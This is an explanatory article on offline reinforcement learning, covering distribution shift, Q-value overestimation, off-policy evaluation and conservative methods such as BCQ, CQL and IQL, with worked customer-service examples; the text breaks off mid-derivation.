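# Offline reinforcement learning, from robot control to language models

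## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what does it learn from?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision-making system on a fixed set of recorded behavior. The records may be a robot's past attempts at stacking blocks, a hospital's treatment files or a customer-service desk's chat logs, and they usually include failures. Each record carries a reward, a number that rates the result. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, repeatedly acting, receiving rewards and adjusting itself, but an offline system never acts in the world while it learns. Researchers developed much of the offline variant on control problems such as robot manipulation and later applied it to chatbots and large language models.

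### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each time step $t$, the world is in a *state* $s_t$ and the learner takes an *action* $a_t$. The learner then receives a *reward* $r_t$, and the world moves to a next state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. This move is called a *transition*, and a sequence of transitions from a starting state to an end is called an *episode*, or trajectory. In a customer-service chat, for example, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the clerk's next reply. The reward might be zero until the customer leaves a rating.

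The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Real observations often violate this assumption (for example, a transcript does not show the customer's mood). Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) note in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most work in the field makes it anyway.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, here usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode at step $H$:

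$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{H} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number of at most 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later; at $\gamma = 1$ they count in full. Most methods in the field estimate one or more of these expected returns:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

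The *value function* $V$ is the expected return from state $s$ if policy $\pi$ chooses every action from then on. The *Q-function* is the expected return if the next action is $a$, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and $\pi$ chooses every action after that. The *advantage*, $Q - V$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. In the chat, $V$ is the average rating to expect from this point on, $Q$ is the average rating to expect if the clerk now offers a refund, and a positive advantage means that offering the refund leads to a higher average rating than the clerk's usual mix of replies.

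Value functions also obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A program can therefore estimate long-run returns from individual transitions, even if no recorded episode shows the whole course of action it is evaluating.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

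Offline reinforcement learning starts from a set of $N$ transitions, $\mathcal{D} = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)\}$, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Whatever produced them is called the *behavior policy*, written $\pi_\beta$. It can be random exploration, hand-written rules, a human expert or an earlier trained system (*Learning from the Test*, 2026), and in practice it is often a mixture. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes a 193-hour robot dataset assembled at DeepMind. About 32 of those hours came from people steering the arm by remote control and about 71 from randomly scripted movement. Around 15% of the human demonstrations in the project failed at their task.

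The aim is the same as in all reinforcement learning, to find the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

but the learner has only $\mathcal{D}$ to find it with. The expectation runs over the episodes that the *new* policy would produce once in use, while the data come from the old one. This mismatch, *distribution shift*, is the main source of trouble in the field.

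Offline training differs from online and off-policy training in who collects the data and when. *Online* training collects new data as it runs, and in its strictest form the current policy must collect a fresh set after every update. *Off-policy* training can also use data from other policies, typically earlier versions of the policy being trained. It stores this data in a buffer and samples it repeatedly, and the buffer usually keeps growing during training. In *offline* training, the behavior policy collects all the data before training begins, the dataset stays fixed, and the new policy first acts after training ends.

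Off-policy and offline algorithms can differ very little in code. In the widely used tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, becomes offline if a programmer fills its buffer with the dataset and sets the number of new steps per round to zero. Q-learning often learns badly this way.

Older papers call the same problem *batch reinforcement learning*. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005), for example, approximated the Q-function from the four-part records described above. The term "offline" has mostly replaced "batch" because "batch" also describes any algorithm that collects a block of data, updates, and then collects another block.

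### Where the rewards come from

Few logs include rewards, but standard offline methods need one for every transition. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that human labels can be costly, while raw recordings are comparatively cheap. Recordings become *annotated demonstrations* when a person or an automated system attaches a reward or score to each step, segment or episode, even if the behavior they show is bad.

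The simplest annotation is a measured outcome, such as whether the customer bought the product or the block ended up in the box. When no instrument measures the outcome, people can judge it. Annotators for Cabi and colleagues watched video of a robot episode and drew a curve under it, higher where the robot was closer to its goal. One person could annotate hundreds of frames a minute this way. The annotators agreed well on which of two moments in an episode was better but poorly on the overall scale, so the researchers used the curves as rankings. They used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgments to score behavior. The model then scored every stored episode, including those the lab had recorded for other tasks, so a fixed amount of human work per task could cover any number of episodes.

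A learned reward can be wrong, and a policy trained to maximize it will exploit the errors. Early reward models in this project gave high scores to unwanted behavior, which the policies then learned. The annotators had to sketch rewards for the episodes that showed this behavior and retrain the model, typically two or three times per task. Policies ran on the real robot between these rounds, so the project as a whole was less purely offline than its individual training runs.

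In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues studied how little annotation is enough. They had about 8,000 recorded episodes of a simulated robot arm for each of four tasks, and marked between 181 and 371 episodes per task as successes, without indicating when in the episode the success occurred. They then trained a classifier on those marks and used it to label every step in the log. Imitating only the marked successes scored between one third and two thirds as high as offline reinforcement learning with the true rewards. Offline reinforcement learning with the classifier's labels came close to the true-reward score on several tasks, so the classifier did not have to be perfect. Yu and colleagues found that a cruder rule, giving every unlabeled transition a reward of zero, often works too, because the extra data can make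 up for the false labels.

More recent work uses vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to do the judging. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, had such a model compare pairs of recorded robot segments and trained a policy directly on its preferences. In simulated manipulation tasks, this method matched or beat other ways of getting rewards from vision-language models. It is less clear that these models can replace people. On *RoboReward* (2026), a benchmark built on recordings of real robots, no model tested did well across all tasks. A reward model trained for the same project narrowed the gap to human-provided rewards but did not close it.

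### Three conversations

The obvious alternative to offline reinforcement learning is *behavior cloning*, which ignores rewards and trains a network to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. It maximizes the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the dataset. *Filtered cloning* does the same after removing the low-scoring episodes. An invented example shows how the methods differ. A shop has kept logs of three chats about missing parcels, each ending with the customer's rating.

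| Customer | Clerk's first reply | Clerk's second reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Asks for the order number | Sends a replacement | 1 |
| Calm | Asks for the order number | Tells the customer to wait a week | 0.5 |
| Furious | Apologizes, asks for the order number | Quotes the terms of sale and closes the chat | 0 |

In each chat, the customer gives the order number after the first reply. Cloning copies what the clerks did, so once the cloned policy has the order number, it chooses each of the three second replies with probability one third. Its expected score is $(1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5$, the same as the clerks' average.

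Filtered cloning gives a conversation a weight of 1 if its score reaches a cut-off and 0 otherwise. With a cut-off of 1, only the first chat is kept, and the policy sends every calm customer a replacement. With a cut-off of 0.5, the policy sends a replacement half the time, and its expected score with calm customers is 0.75. Both cut-offs exclude the furious customer's chat, which is the only example in the data of how to open a chat with a furious customer.

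Offline reinforcement learning keeps all three conversations together with their scores. Take $\gamma = 1$ and a reward of zero before the final rating, and treat "the clerk has the order number" as a single state $k$. The recorded replies in $k$ have Q-values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The clerks' average there is $V(k) = 0.5$, so the advantages are $+0.5$, $0$ and $-0.5$. The calculation then runs backward to the opening. For the best possible policy the Bellman equation takes the best next action in place of the average one:

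$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The apology to the furious customer leads to $k$, where the best reply is worth 1. The apology is therefore also worth 1, even though the only chat that contains it scored 0. The learned policy apologizes, asks for the number and sends a replacement, although no clerk in the log did all three. Researchers call this recombination *stitching*, and it is the main thing offline reinforcement learning can do that cloning cannot.

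The example also shows the assumptions behind the calculation. Both furious and calm customers are in state $k$ once they have typed in an order number. If they are still very different at that point, $k$ is really two states and the sum is wrong. Each Q-value is also based on only one rating, which isn't enough to distinguish a good reply from a lucky one. The log has no data on replies that no clerk tried, such as a voucher, but a neural network will still produce a Q-value for the voucher.

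### How much bad data can it stand?

If the records come from a perfect performer there is nothing to gain over imitation, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the offline problem as collapsing into imitation in that case. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out what happens as the data get worse. They measured the quality of the data by a number $C^*$, which is 1 if the best policy produced the data and grows as the data cover that policy's choices less well. For tasks whose total return cannot exceed 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, they bounded the shortfall from the best policy as follows:

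$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}$$

$$\text{offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of recorded transitions and $H$ is the effective length of the task. The first term for cloning does not contain $N$, so if the data are flawed, more of the same data will not remove the flaw from the clone. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink toward zero as the dataset grows, provided that the data cover the best policy's choices at all. With perfect data, however, no method can improve on cloning's bound by more than logarithmic factors. These are worst-case results for problems with a countable list of states, which are very different from problems where a neural network processes camera images.

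The same team's experiments support this, though the offline method generally needed careful tuning to beat cloning. On a simulated task in which a robot arm had to clear an object away, open a drawer and grasp what was inside, a policy cloned from a scripted expert succeeded 14.5% of the time. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that Kumar had helped to develop, reached 85.7% on an equal amount of data from a noisy version of the expert, including failed attempts. The failures helped because they showed what happens off the expert's path. On one maze task with expert data, however, the offline method succeeded only 20.8% of the time without tuning, compared with 53.2% for cloning, and tuning raised it only to 55.9%. The tuning required expertise but no live trials.

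Filtering is an easier way to handle bad data, but it has drawbacks. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) notes that filtering can do no better than the best performance in the dataset. Filtering also leaves less data to learn from. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) reports a pick-and-place experiment on a real robot in which cloning scored 0.72 when trained on only the better half of the episodes and 0.82 when trained on all of them, though the scores varied widely from trial to trial.

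### Why give up live interaction?

Researchers train programs on existing data mostly because learning by trial and error in the real world is expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues consider a program that recommends medical treatments. Doctors would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and they would not let a half-trained one learn from its mistakes, but records of past treatments already exist. A sales chatbot would need live conversations with very large numbers of real customers, many of whom would talk to it before it worked well. Robots are slow and wear out. Cabi and colleagues contrast them with OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, which played through 180 years of simulated games every day, whereas a real robot arm can't run faster than real time.

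The other reason is that stored data can be reused. An online learner in the strict sense discards its experience after each update, while a stored dataset can serve later experiments and, with new annotations, later tasks. Levine and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could learn to make onion-and-carrot soup from the two recordings without cooking anything new. A policy trained offline can also keep learning online, from a safer starting point than random behavior.

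An online learner that is unsure about an action can try it, but an offline learner has only the results of the actions the behavior policy happened to try. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the theory, states that if the behavior policy never visited a state that the best policy would pass through, no algorithm can reliably improve on the behavior policy there.

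## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning fail on a fixed dataset?

Q-learning often fails on a fixed dataset because it must estimate the values of actions the dataset does not contain, and its training rule favors actions whose values it overestimates.

### The maximum over untried actions

Q-learning repeats three steps. It draws a transition $(s, a, r, s')$ from the data, computes a target

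$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

and adjusts the Q-network so that $Q(s,a)$ moves toward $y$. Researchers call this update a *backup*, because it carries value from $s'$ back to $s$. The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but not $a'$. The maximum runs over every action that is possible in $s'$, including those that nobody took there, and for these the network's output is a guess from other data.

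In the example of the missing parcels, no clerk ever offered a voucher. Suppose that a voucher would earn a rating of 0.6, but the network's estimate is 1.4, which is more than any customer can give. The best value in state $k$, where the clerk has the order number, is then 1.4 instead of 1. The target for the apology that leads to $k$ also rises to 1.4, and the trained policy offers vouchers. If the network had underestimated the rating by the same amount, at −0.2, the error would have done no harm, because the target uses only the highest value in $k$, which would still have been that of sending a replacement.

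The bias therefore appears even if the network's errors average zero. Take ten actions that are all truly worth 0, and give each estimate an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The expected error of any one estimate is zero, but the expected value of the largest of the ten is about 1.54. If all rewards are zero and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first backup puts about $0.9 \times 1.54 \approx 1.4$ into the state before. The next backup starts from values that are already too high and adds the same bias again:

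$$b_{n+1} = 0.9\,(b_n + 1.54)$$

The overestimate $b_n$ is about 9.0 after ten backups and approaches $0.9 \times 1.54 / (1 - 0.9) \approx 13.9$, although every true value is 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the limit is about 152. In a real network the errors of similar actions are correlated and change during training, so the actual bias may be smaller or larger.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the underlying problem *extrapolation error* and traced it to several related causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action being evaluated. When outcomes are random, a few recorded transitions may misrepresent what usually follows. Training also weights each transition by how often it occurs in the log, so the network can be inaccurate on actions that the old policy rarely took, even if the new policy takes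 them frequently.

Their smallest example has two states, two actions and no randomness. Action $a_1$ earns a reward of 1 in state $s_0$, and no other state-action pair earns a reward. In the data, the agent behaves perfectly, taking $a_1$ in $s_0$ and then $a_0$ in $s_1$, which returns it to $s_0$. An older method is trained on these data. It estimates the value of an action by averaging over similar states in which the data contain that action. Each action occurs only once, so the method assigns it the same value in both states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these values are about 5.26 for $a_1$ and 4.74 for $a_0$. Both are correct for the recorded pairs, but because $a_1$ has the higher value, the resulting policy chooses it everywhere, including in $s_1$, where it earns nothing, whereas behavior cloning would have copied the perfect policy.

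### Why live data correct the error

An online learner makes the same mistakes, but it acts on them and sees the results. If it overestimates the voucher's value, it offers one, receives a rating of 0.6 and stores the result, and later updates pull the estimate down. Overestimates can be useful online because they lead the learner to try unfamiliar actions. Offline, the policy settles on the same overrated action, but there are no new transitions to correct the estimate. Each round of training then uses the inflated values to compute the next targets.

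More training can therefore make an offline policy worse. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Kumar and others in which a standard algorithm learned to control a simulated running robot from a fixed dataset. The policy's return improved at first, then fell sharply as training continued. A larger dataset generally did not prevent the fall, which suggests that the cause was not simply overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples.

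During training, the Q-network only receives states from the log, so distribution shift causes errors through unfamiliar actions. Once the policy is in use, its actions also lead it into unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy cloned from data in which every action is correct. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in familiar states, a single mistake can take it to a state that isn't in the data, where it may continue to err until the episode ends. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$, where $H$ is the length of the episode. If someone runs the learned policy and supplies the correct actions for the states it reaches as training data, the number grows only with $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is roughly 10 mistakes compared with 0.1.

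Programmers already had ways to stabilize online Q-learning. Double Q-learning picks an action with one value estimate and evaluates it with another, so that the same errors don't affect both steps. Target networks compute the training targets from an older copy of the Q-network. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a study of chemical process control, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) maintain that these techniques, or vast amounts of data, reduce the overestimation only slightly. They state this as background and did not test it, and some of the experiments below are more encouraging.

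### One dataset, two learners

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the problem on simulated robots, including Hopper, a single leg that has to hop forward. Motor commands are continuous numbers, so a program cannot list every action to find the best one. The learner was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains a second network, the policy, to output the action with the highest estimated value. The researchers first trained one DDPG agent in the usual way, by letting it act. They then trained another from scratch that never acted, using three kinds of data:

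- **Final buffer:** all one million transitions that the first agent had collected over its training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety.
- **Concurrent:** the first agent's data as they arrived. Both agents trained side by side on the same transitions, but only the first one acted.
- **Imitation:** one million transitions from an agent that had already finished training.

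In all three settings, the agent that never acted did much worse than the agent that supplied its data. With the expert data, it quickly began choosing actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Its estimates were also highly unstable in the final-buffer setting, even though the data there was large and noisy.

The concurrent setting is the most informative, although it was not strictly offline because its dataset grew during training. The two agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the passive one performed worse in every trial. The acting agent's value estimates stayed stable, while the passive agent's diverged. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the two initial policies. The acting agent tried the actions it had overestimated, so the shared data corrected its errors. The passive agent overestimated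 other actions, and nothing led the acting agent to try those.

These experiments suggested that off-policy algorithms had worked well largely because most of their data came from their own recent policies. Fujimoto and colleagues then developed BCQ, a method that keeps the policy's actions close to those in the dataset.

### Logged Atari games

A much larger experiment soon seemed to show the opposite. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2020) trained five deep Q-network (DQN) agents, which use the neural-network form of Q-learning, on each of 60 Atari video games and stored all of the roughly 50 million transitions from each agent. It then trained new agents on these logs alone, without constraining them to stay close to the recorded actions.

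The table compares them with the fully trained online DQN, whose score in each game counts as 100%, while random play counts as 0%.

| Algorithm, trained offline | Median score over 60 games | Games in which it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original version | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with the Adam optimizer | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, was enough to make plain DQN outperform the agent that had produced the data. QR-DQN estimates the whole spread of possible returns instead of only their average. REM, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, trains on random mixtures of many Q-estimates. Neither method requires knowing which policy produced the data.

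The scores somewhat overstate how well the offline agents would do in practice. Their performance declined after a certain number of updates, and the researchers chose when to stop by letting the agents play the real games, which someone with only a log could not have done. Even so, the best agents learned to play better than any policy in their data, which Fujimoto's passive learner had not come close to doing.

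### Coverage

Much of the difference comes from *coverage*, which is how fully a dataset contains the states a new policy would visit and the actions it would choose. If the dataset records what happened after an action, training on that outcome lowers an inflated estimate of the action's value, much as a live trial would. Levine and colleagues point out that when the behavior policy chooses actions uniformly at random, no action is out of distribution, and standard algorithms can do very well.

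The Atari logs came close to this in practice. They contained play from every stage of the agents' training, from clumsy to skilled, along with occasional random moves. The games also have only a few joystick actions, whereas Hopper has a continuous range of motor commands that no dataset can cover completely. Variety in the logs mattered more than skill, since on most games, agents trained only on the first tenth of the log, when DQN still played badly, outperformed the best policy in that part.

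The size of the dataset also mattered. Agarwal and colleagues drew random episodes from the full logs of five games, which kept the same mixture of good and bad play. With 10% of the data, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the online DQN on most of these games, but with 1% their performance collapsed. They also report that a separate study led by Fujimoto had found that standard algorithms failed on Atari games when all the data came from a single, partly trained policy. So the games themselves did not make offline learning easy.

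Fujimoto and colleagues also found two toy tasks where DDPG succeeded on a fixed dataset. It learned to swing up a pendulum and to reach with a two-jointed arm from just 5,000 random steps, because the tasks were small enough for random movement to cover them. On larger tasks, random behavior usually isn't enough, because it tries every action but reaches only a small part of the state space.

The choice of algorithm mattered as well as coverage. Agarwal and colleagues repeated a version of the final-buffer test with TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses the lower of two value estimates in its targets. Trained offline on a DDPG agent's data, TD3 clearly outperformed both that agent and an offline DDPG learner, and did about as well as BCQ. Part of the failure that Fujimoto and colleagues had measured was therefore due to DDPG itself. The result also suggests that Durkin and colleagues are too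 dismissive of the older techniques, at least where the data are varied. Logs from a factory or a clinic are often much less varied, because staff and control systems tend to respond to the same situation in the same way.

### Judging a policy from the log

The same lack of evidence also makes it hard to compare several policies trained offline and discard the bad ones. Doing so without running them requires *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating a policy's return from another policy's data. The learned Q-function is a poor basis for this estimate because its values may be wrong.

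*Importance weighting* avoids the Q-function. It counts each recorded episode more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. The probabilities of the world's responses are the same under both policies and cancel out, which leaves only the action probabilities:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{H}\frac{\pi(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)}{\pi_\beta(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)}\right)R^i$$

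Here $R^i$ is the return of episode $i$. In the parcel example, the clerks sent a replacement in one chat out of three, and the new policy always sends one. The chat with the replacement gets a weight of 3 and the other two get 0, so the estimate is $(3 \times 1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1$. The estimate is correct on average over many possible logs, but in this log it depends entirely on one customer's rating.

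The problem is far worse in longer episodes because the ratios multiply. If the old policy takes a certain action 75% of the time and the new policy takes it 90% of the time, the ratio is 1.2. An episode with this action at all 50 steps gets a weight of $1.2^{50} \approx 9{,}100$. A more typical episode from the old policy has this action at 38 steps and the alternative, with a ratio of $0.10/0.25 = 0.4$, at the other 12, so its weight is $1.2^{38} \times 0.4^{12} \approx 0.017$. The episode with the large weight occurs only about once in 1.8 million, but it counts as much as about 500,000 typical ones. Most logs will contain few or no episodes with large weights, and the estimate will vary widely depending on which ones they contain.

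Statisticians can reduce the swings in several ways. They can divide by the sum of the weights, which adds some bias, or leave out the ratios for steps that come after a given reward, since later actions cannot have affected it. *Doubly robust* estimators combine the weights with a learned estimate of the Q-values and remain unbiased if either the behavior policy's probabilities are known or the learned model is right. Other methods estimate how much more often the new policy would visit each state, which avoids multiplying ratios over the whole episode. Levine and colleagues conclude that all such estimates still become unusable when the two policies differ too much. Human records add another difficulty because nobody writes down the probability that a clerk or a doctor would have acted differently. If that probability was zero, the records contain no outcomes for the alternative action,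 and weighting cannot supply them.

Importance weighting is most useful for small changes to an existing policy. Levine and colleagues describe methods that calculate a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return, so a user can require that bound to be at least as high as the old policy's return. A large improvement usually requires very different behavior, and the bound is then likely to be too loose to give this assurance.

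## How can a value function be learned without trusting untried actions?

Q-learning goes wrong offline because its training target takes a maximum over next actions. Researchers have addressed this by limiting the actions a policy may choose, by lowering the estimated values of actions missing from the data, and by computing targets from recorded actions alone. All three are forms of *pessimism*, the principle that a learner should treat an action as bad if the data contain no evidence about it.

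### Keeping the policy near the data

BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, maximizes Q-values only over actions that resemble those in the data for a given state. A generative network learns to produce such actions. For each next state $s'$, it generates $n$ candidates, a second network shifts each one by at most $\Phi$, and BCQ selects the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ resembles behavior cloning when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as $n$ grows and $\Phi$ widens to the full range of actions. It also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which reduces the value of states where the two estimates differ.

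In the parcel example, the maximum in state $k$ would be taken over only the three replies that clerks sent. The voucher's inflated value of 1.4 would never enter a target, and the apology would get its correct value of 1. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a version of BCQ with a lookup table instead of networks finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any state in the data, this policy does at least as well as the behavior policy. The proof assumes that outcomes aren't random, so one record of an action is enough to learn its outcome. They also tested BCQ on 100,000 transitions from a simulated robot expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this demonstrator, while cloning and standard deep reinforcement learning did poorly.

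Staying near the behavior policy is a handicap if that policy was bad. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, consider data from nearly random behavior. A policy that has to match the old action probabilities will also act nearly at random, even if the data contain enough evidence to learn a good policy. Their method, BEAR, therefore aims to constrain only the *support*. The new policy may choose any action that the behavior policy took with more than a small probability $\epsilon$, and may choose it every time. They bounded the eventual gap to the best policy's value by

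$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,b(\Pi)\right]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of permitted policies and $\delta$ is the average error of a single backup. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the permitted policies can differ from the data, and $b(\Pi)$ measures how much value is lost because the best policy may not be among them. A looser constraint raises $C$ and lowers $b$. Since the behavior policy's probabilities are usually unknown, BEAR approximates the constraint by comparing actions sampled from the data with actions sampled from the new policy.

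Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did without the generative models and statistical distances. Their method, TD3+BC, takes the online algorithm TD3, rescales the states and adds one cloning term to the loss that the policy is trained to minimize:

$$L_\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lvert a_i - \pi(s_i)\rvert^2 - \lambda\, Q\big(s_i, \pi(s_i)\big)\Big)$$

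The squared term pulls the policy's action toward the logged one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the estimated value relative to that pull. If $Q$ rises with slope $m$ as the action moves away from the logged one, the policy settles at a distance of $\lambda m/2$. A steep but false slope can therefore still move the policy to a bad action, and doubling every reward doubles the distance unless $\lambda$ is halved. The squared term also averages conflicting actions. If half the drivers in a log steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, it pulls the policy toward driving straight ahead. Even so, TD3+BC matched much more elaborate methods in less than half their running time.

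### Lowering the values of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the Q-function and puts no direct constraint on the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error between $Q(s,a)$ and its target. For a logged action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is

$$\alpha\left(\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

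The sum runs over all possible actions, and its logarithm is a smooth approximation of the largest Q-value. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers the Q-values of the actions that currently look best and raises the Q-value of the logged action.

Suppose the logged action has a value of 1.0 and two untried actions have values of 3.0 and 0.5. The exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 1.65, and the logarithm of their sum, 24.45, is 3.20. The penalty is $(3.20 - 1.0)\,\alpha \approx 2.20\,\alpha$. Its gradient with respect to each untried action's value is $\alpha$ times that action's share of the sum, which is $0.82\,\alpha$ for the action valued at 3.0 and $0.07\,\alpha$ for the one valued at 0.5. For the logged action, it is $(0.11 - 1)\,\alpha = -0.89\,\alpha$. A training step moves each value against its gradient, so it pushes the suspiciously high 3.0 down about twelve times as hard as the 0.5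 and pushes the logged value up. The squared error keeps the logged value close to its target, but it doesn't apply to the untried values.

When the log contains several actions for the same state, the gradient for each is $\alpha$ times the difference between its share of the exponentials and its share of the log. In state $k$ of the parcel example, the three recorded replies have values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the voucher's estimate is 1.4. The penalty pushes the voucher's estimate down with a gradient of $0.43\,\alpha$ and pushes the estimates for all three recorded replies up. The strongest upward push, $0.23\,\alpha$, goes to closing the chat, the worst reply, because clerks chose it more often than its low value warrants. CQL can therefore overestimate individual recorded actions, which its guarantee allows.

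The guarantee concerns the policy's average value in a state. If the penalty draws its actions from the policy under evaluation and $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated $V^\pi(s)$ is, with high probability, no higher than the true value in any state in the data. Leaving aside sampling error, the penalty lowers the estimate for a single decision by

$$\alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

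The reduction is zero if the new policy copies the old one. The clerks sent a replacement in one case out of three, so the estimate for a policy that always sends one falls by $(3-1)\,\alpha = 2\alpha$. The estimate for a policy that always takes an action found in 1% of the records falls by $99\,\alpha$. These reductions add up over the steps of an episode.

The proof assumes that the behavior policy gives every action some probability in every recorded state, which real logs often violate. It also assumes that the Q-function can represent each update exactly, although Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear functions and, under a simplified theory of training, to neural networks. The proof also requires the policy to change slowly during training. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as the data grow, but users can't easily check that a run meets this condition because it depends on quantities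 they don't know. Kumar and colleagues compared estimated values with actual returns on three tasks. CQL's estimates were too low, as intended, while BEAR and groups of ordinary Q-networks tended to overestimate.

CQL also did much better than QR-DQN and REM on small Atari logs. With 1% of the data, it scored 14,012 points on the game Q\*bert, compared with 384 for QR-DQN and 343 for REM. With 10% of the data, its lead was smaller, and it scored highest on only three of the five games.

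*Model-based* methods apply pessimism to a learned simulator. They use the logged data to train a model of the world's transitions, then train the policy in that model, subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) count such penalties among the main forms of conservatism in the field. These methods depend on reliable estimates of where the model's predictions are likely to be wrong.

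### Using only recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks the Q-network about an untried action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a value function and a Q-function together, with two losses averaged over the dataset:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\lvert \tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\rvert\, u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

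$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Squared errors therefore get a weight of $\tau$ when $V$ is too low for a recorded action and $1-\tau$ when it is too high. With $\tau = 0.5$, the weights are equal and $V$ settles at the average. With $\tau = 0.9$, being too low gets nine times the weight of being too high by the same amount, so $V$ moves toward the values of the better actions. Statisticians call the result the $\tau$-*expectile* and the fitting procedure *expectile regression*.

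Suppose that a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 1. If $V = m$, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tau(1-m)^2 + (1-\tau)m^2\right]$$

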